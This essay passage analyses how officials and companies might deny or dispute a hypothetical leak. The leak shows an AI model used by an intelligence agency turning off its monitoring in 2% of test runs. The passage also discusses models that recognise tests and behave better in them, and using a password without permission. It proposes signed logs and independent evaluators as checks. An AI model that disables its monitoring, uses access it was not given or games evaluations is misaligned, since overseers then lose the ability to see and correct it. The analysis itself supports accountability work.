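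Outside evaluators could partly avoid this problem by testing the model at the company and publishing how it behaved without saying who uses it. Congress or a regulator could then reason from assumed facts, as Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal does, and ask what precautions an intelligence agency should take if it did use a model that turns off its monitoring in 2% of tests. These tests would not reveal how the model behaves with the agency's own instructions, tools and data, which may differ from the test conditions.

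The evaluators also need to be independent of the agency. Under a presidential order of June 2026, the NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to need special scrutiny, but the NSA reportedly uses such models itself. El-Mallawany cites an essay in which Jake Taylor, the founding director of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, argued that the government should set up public, standardised testing tools. Public tests would let outsiders check official claims, but a developer could train its model to pass them.

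### Denials that depend on a definition

If officials do comment, they can deny the newspaper's story by using its key words more narrowly than readers do:

- **"The model is not misaligned."** They may reserve the word for a model that pursues a secret plan, and call the 20 test runs errors.
- **"It has not been deployed."** They may mean that the agency is only running a trial, or that the version in the tests never left the company. OpenAI made a similar point about the Hugging Face breach.
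- **"It is under control."** They may mean only that the model has done no known harm, or that another system watches it. In *AI 2027* the less worried staff argue that Agent-4 can't do much damage while Agent-3 monitors it, although Agent-4 is much the smarter of the two.

The official statements on cryptography show why such wording needs close reading. The three federal offices said on December 2 that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That would still be true if the threat were immediate but narrow, or widespread but a year away. There is no sign that officials were hiding either kind of threat, and they had good reason to prevent a panic. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

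A reassurance can also be accurate about one finding and misleading about the rest. On November 30 Anthropic published research on possible weaknesses in lattice cryptography, which many experts hope will withstand future quantum computers. *Kobeissi says Anthropic's cryptography result is 'very significant'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an unnamed US government source called the company's work theoretical. That was a fair description of the lattice papers, but two days later the government announced the other discoveries, which affected systems in use and which the companies later said were unrelated to the lattice research. The source may not have known about them, but anyone who took the remark to describe everything the labs had found would still have been wrong.

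James Clapper's colleagues and OpenAI both chose words that left out something important, so officials would probably do the same with a leak about misalignment. The best response is to ask whether specific events happened, rather than whether a label applies. Officials would find it much harder to evade "Has any version of this model ever turned off its monitoring without instructions?" than "Is it misaligned?"

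A law requiring incident reports could use the same approach by listing events that a company must report whatever it calls them, such as a model disabling its monitoring or using a password without permission. By September 2026 members of Congress from both parties had introduced bills on AI incident reporting or emergency shutdown, according to El-Mallawany. A reporting law would help only if somebody noticed the event, which is harder when the model has turned off the recording. Legislators might also exempt classified work, or have the reports sent to an office that keeps them secret, as the EU does.

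### "An artificial test", "an old version", "already fixed"

The company could accept that the leaked documents are genuine but argue that they don't matter. It could make three obvious arguments for this, and each could be correct.

The company could say that the test was artificial. Researchers often set up situations that tempt a model to misbehave, because waiting for a rare failure in ordinary work would take too long. The 2% figure may therefore be far too high for real use. It could also be too low if the model recognises tests and behaves better in them, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. If the agency gives the model 5,000 tasks a day, a 2% rate means 100 incidents daily, and even if the real rate were a hundred times lower, there would still be about one a day. Calling the test artificial is therefore not an adequate response unless the company also estimates the real rate.

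The second reply is that the tests involved an old version. A transcript may include a version number, but outsiders can't compare it with the agency's version if the agency won't say what it uses. The agency would have difficulty giving this reply, because saying that it has moved to a newer version would confirm that it uses the model. The company could more easily say that it has replaced the old version for all its customers.

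The third is that the company has already fixed the problem. Suppose it runs the test again 100 times and the model behaves every time. If a model misbehaves in a share *r* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is:

chance of a clean result = (1 − *r*)^*n*

With *r* at 2% and *n* at 100, the result is about 13%, so a company that had changed nothing would have roughly a one in eight chance of a clean result. With 500 runs, the chance falls to about 1 in 24,000. But even 500 clean runs can't rule out that the model has learned to recognise this test. New tests, written by people who had no part in training the model, would be better evidence of a real fix.

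Companies and governments already reply this way, as the White House did about the Iran assessment and OpenAI did about the wiki. It is much less certain whether such a reply would persuade the public in a misalignment case, because nobody appears to have tested it.

An evaluator with access to the current model, the old version and the training records could check all three claims, but could miss evidence it was not shown. The material that OpenAI showed METR and Redwood Research, for example, did not cover the wiki posts. For classified work, the evaluator would also need security clearance and access to the agency's own logs. It might still report months after the leak, as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board did on the phone records.

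### Accusing the insider of helping China or a rival company

Officials could accuse the insider of betraying the country, helping China or serving a competitor, but none of these accusations would change what the model did in the 20 runs. The accusation of betrayal might lead to a prosecution, since the documents concern classified work.

The accusation about China would sound plausible because espionage against AI companies is a real concern. In *AI 2027*, the government wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and catches an actual Chinese spy. A leak that led to a pause could also help China, whatever the insider intended. One of Reuters' sources said that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, and that the pause in cryptography research had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. But the NSA had asked for that pause, so the government evidently accepts that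 some dangers are worth a delay. The benefit to China therefore can't by itself be a reason to ignore the memo.

The accusation about a rival would also have some basis, because AI companies compete for government work and some have had disputes with the government. Defense One reported that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company declined to relax limits on certain military uses of its models. Anthropic sued, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. If the leaked memo concerned a company in such a dispute, the company's supporters could accuse officials of exploiting the leak, while officials could accuse the company's critics of exaggerating it.

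The insider's motive matters for some of the evidence, because a hostile insider could choose the 12 most alarming transcripts and leave out the explanation for the other eight. The memo also depends on its writers' judgement. The full table of 1,000 runs leaves less room for selection, and a check of the original logs leaves even less. The experiments on scientists' claims suggest that attacking the insider's honesty could work, but applying their results to leaked AI records is an inference, and a weak one if somebody has authenticated the records.

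The insider would be in a stronger position if they first reported the problem through the approved route for intelligence staff, because Congress's intelligence committees can demand the full records instead of relying on those the insider chose. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit, has supported Senator Chuck Grassley's bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

This route has serious limits. Senators who learn classified facts may be unable to discuss them, as Ron Wyden was before the Snowden leaks. An employee of an AI company may not know which law applies, especially if nobody treated the test results as classified when the researchers produced them. If the government did to safety research what Reuters' source feared for cryptography, a foreign researcher might even lose the right to read their own memo. Legal protection against dismissal might not protect either of them from prosecution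 for talking to a newspaper.

### Calling the transcripts fake

The transcripts are the most vivid part of the leak and the easiest to fake, since anyone can type plain text. If the company sells a public version of the model, a forger could ask it to write an alarming transcript, and the style would match. A transcript can also be genuine but misleading. Someone could instruct the model to play a rebellious AI, then delete the instruction and leak the rest.

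Outsiders would struggle to check the transcripts in this hypothetical leak, because reproducing them requires the same version of the model, with the same instructions and tools. Some cryptography results are easier to verify. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can run the code for the attack on a weaker version of HAWK and see whether it recovers the secret keys within a few hours. The claimed speed-up in attacking AES is harder to check and may need experts, though it is still easier to check than the transcripts.

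Even access to the model might not settle the question quickly. If the model turns off the recording in 2% of runs, an honest official who tries 50 times has about a 36% chance of never seeing it happen. The official could then truthfully say that the government had been unable to reproduce the behaviour. The official would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

None of the experiments on the liar's dividend used leaked AI transcripts. The main American studies found that false claims of misinformation worked more reliably against text than against video, so transcripts may be vulnerable. But a newspaper with a memo, test results and named witnesses would have more evidence than the participants in those studies saw, and prosecuting the insider for the leak would undercut the government's claim that the documents were forged.

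Signed logs would give outsiders a much better check. They could work like this:

1. Each time the model acts, logging software saves the instructions, the output, the model's version and the time.
2. The software calculates a hash, like those in signed emails, from this record and the hash of the previous one. Any later change to an old record then changes every hash that follows.
3. The software signs the latest hash with a private key and regularly sends it to an outside body. The hash does not reveal the text.
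4. If a transcript leaks, anyone with the full record and the hashes around it can check whether it matches what the outside body received.

The first limit is that a signature proves only what the software recorded, and in this case the misbehaviour is turning that software off. Regular signals to the outside body would at least reveal the gap, but not what the model did during it. Second, the insider would have to copy complete records. If they removed the name of a foreign target, the record would no longer match its hash, unless the software had hashed each part separately. Third, an intelligence agency may refuse to let a classified system send anything to outsiders, even hashes. The company could still use signed logs for its own tests, which produced the leaked transcripts.

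### When the leak is wrong or dangerous to publish

The insider may be honest and still misunderstand the evidence. Safety researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to misbehave, called a "model organism", so that they can study how to detect misbehavior. A transcript from one would be real, but it would not show that the agency's model behaves in the same way. If officials answered that the newspaper had mistaken a research model for the real one, they might be right, and the training records would show whether they were.

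The cryptography story also included a false alarm. In late November 2026, Elon Musk wrote that a "few people" had told him an AI lab could break RSA-2048, an encryption standard that protects much of the internet (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery*). Many versions of the rumour named Anthropic. The company then published its lattice papers, which had nothing to do with RSA (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*).

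The rumour had some basis, because the labs did have secret findings about encryption in current use. But by VandeHei's account they had not broken it. A denial that any lab had cracked RSA-2048 would therefore have been true, as far as anyone has publicly shown, but it would have omitted the more important fact that the labs had found other weaknesses. Someone who assumed that every official denial was a cover-up would have believed the wrong story.

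A foreign government could also forge a misalignment leak to slow down an American company. The forgery would work best if the American government had already called genuine documents fake, because readers would then have little reason to trust a truthful denial. Signed logs and independent evaluators would protect an honest agency by giving it evidence other than its own word.

An accurate leak can also do harm. The imaginary transcripts might reveal how to disable a common monitoring tool, or which foreign network the agency had entered. The newspaper could publish the test results and describe the behaviour but omit the commands and the target. It could also ask an outside evaluator to check the full transcripts in private. But the evaluator may need the company's help to run the model, and asking for help could reveal which files had leaked. If only a few employees had opened those files,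 the company could quickly identify the source, as the NSA did with Reality Winner.
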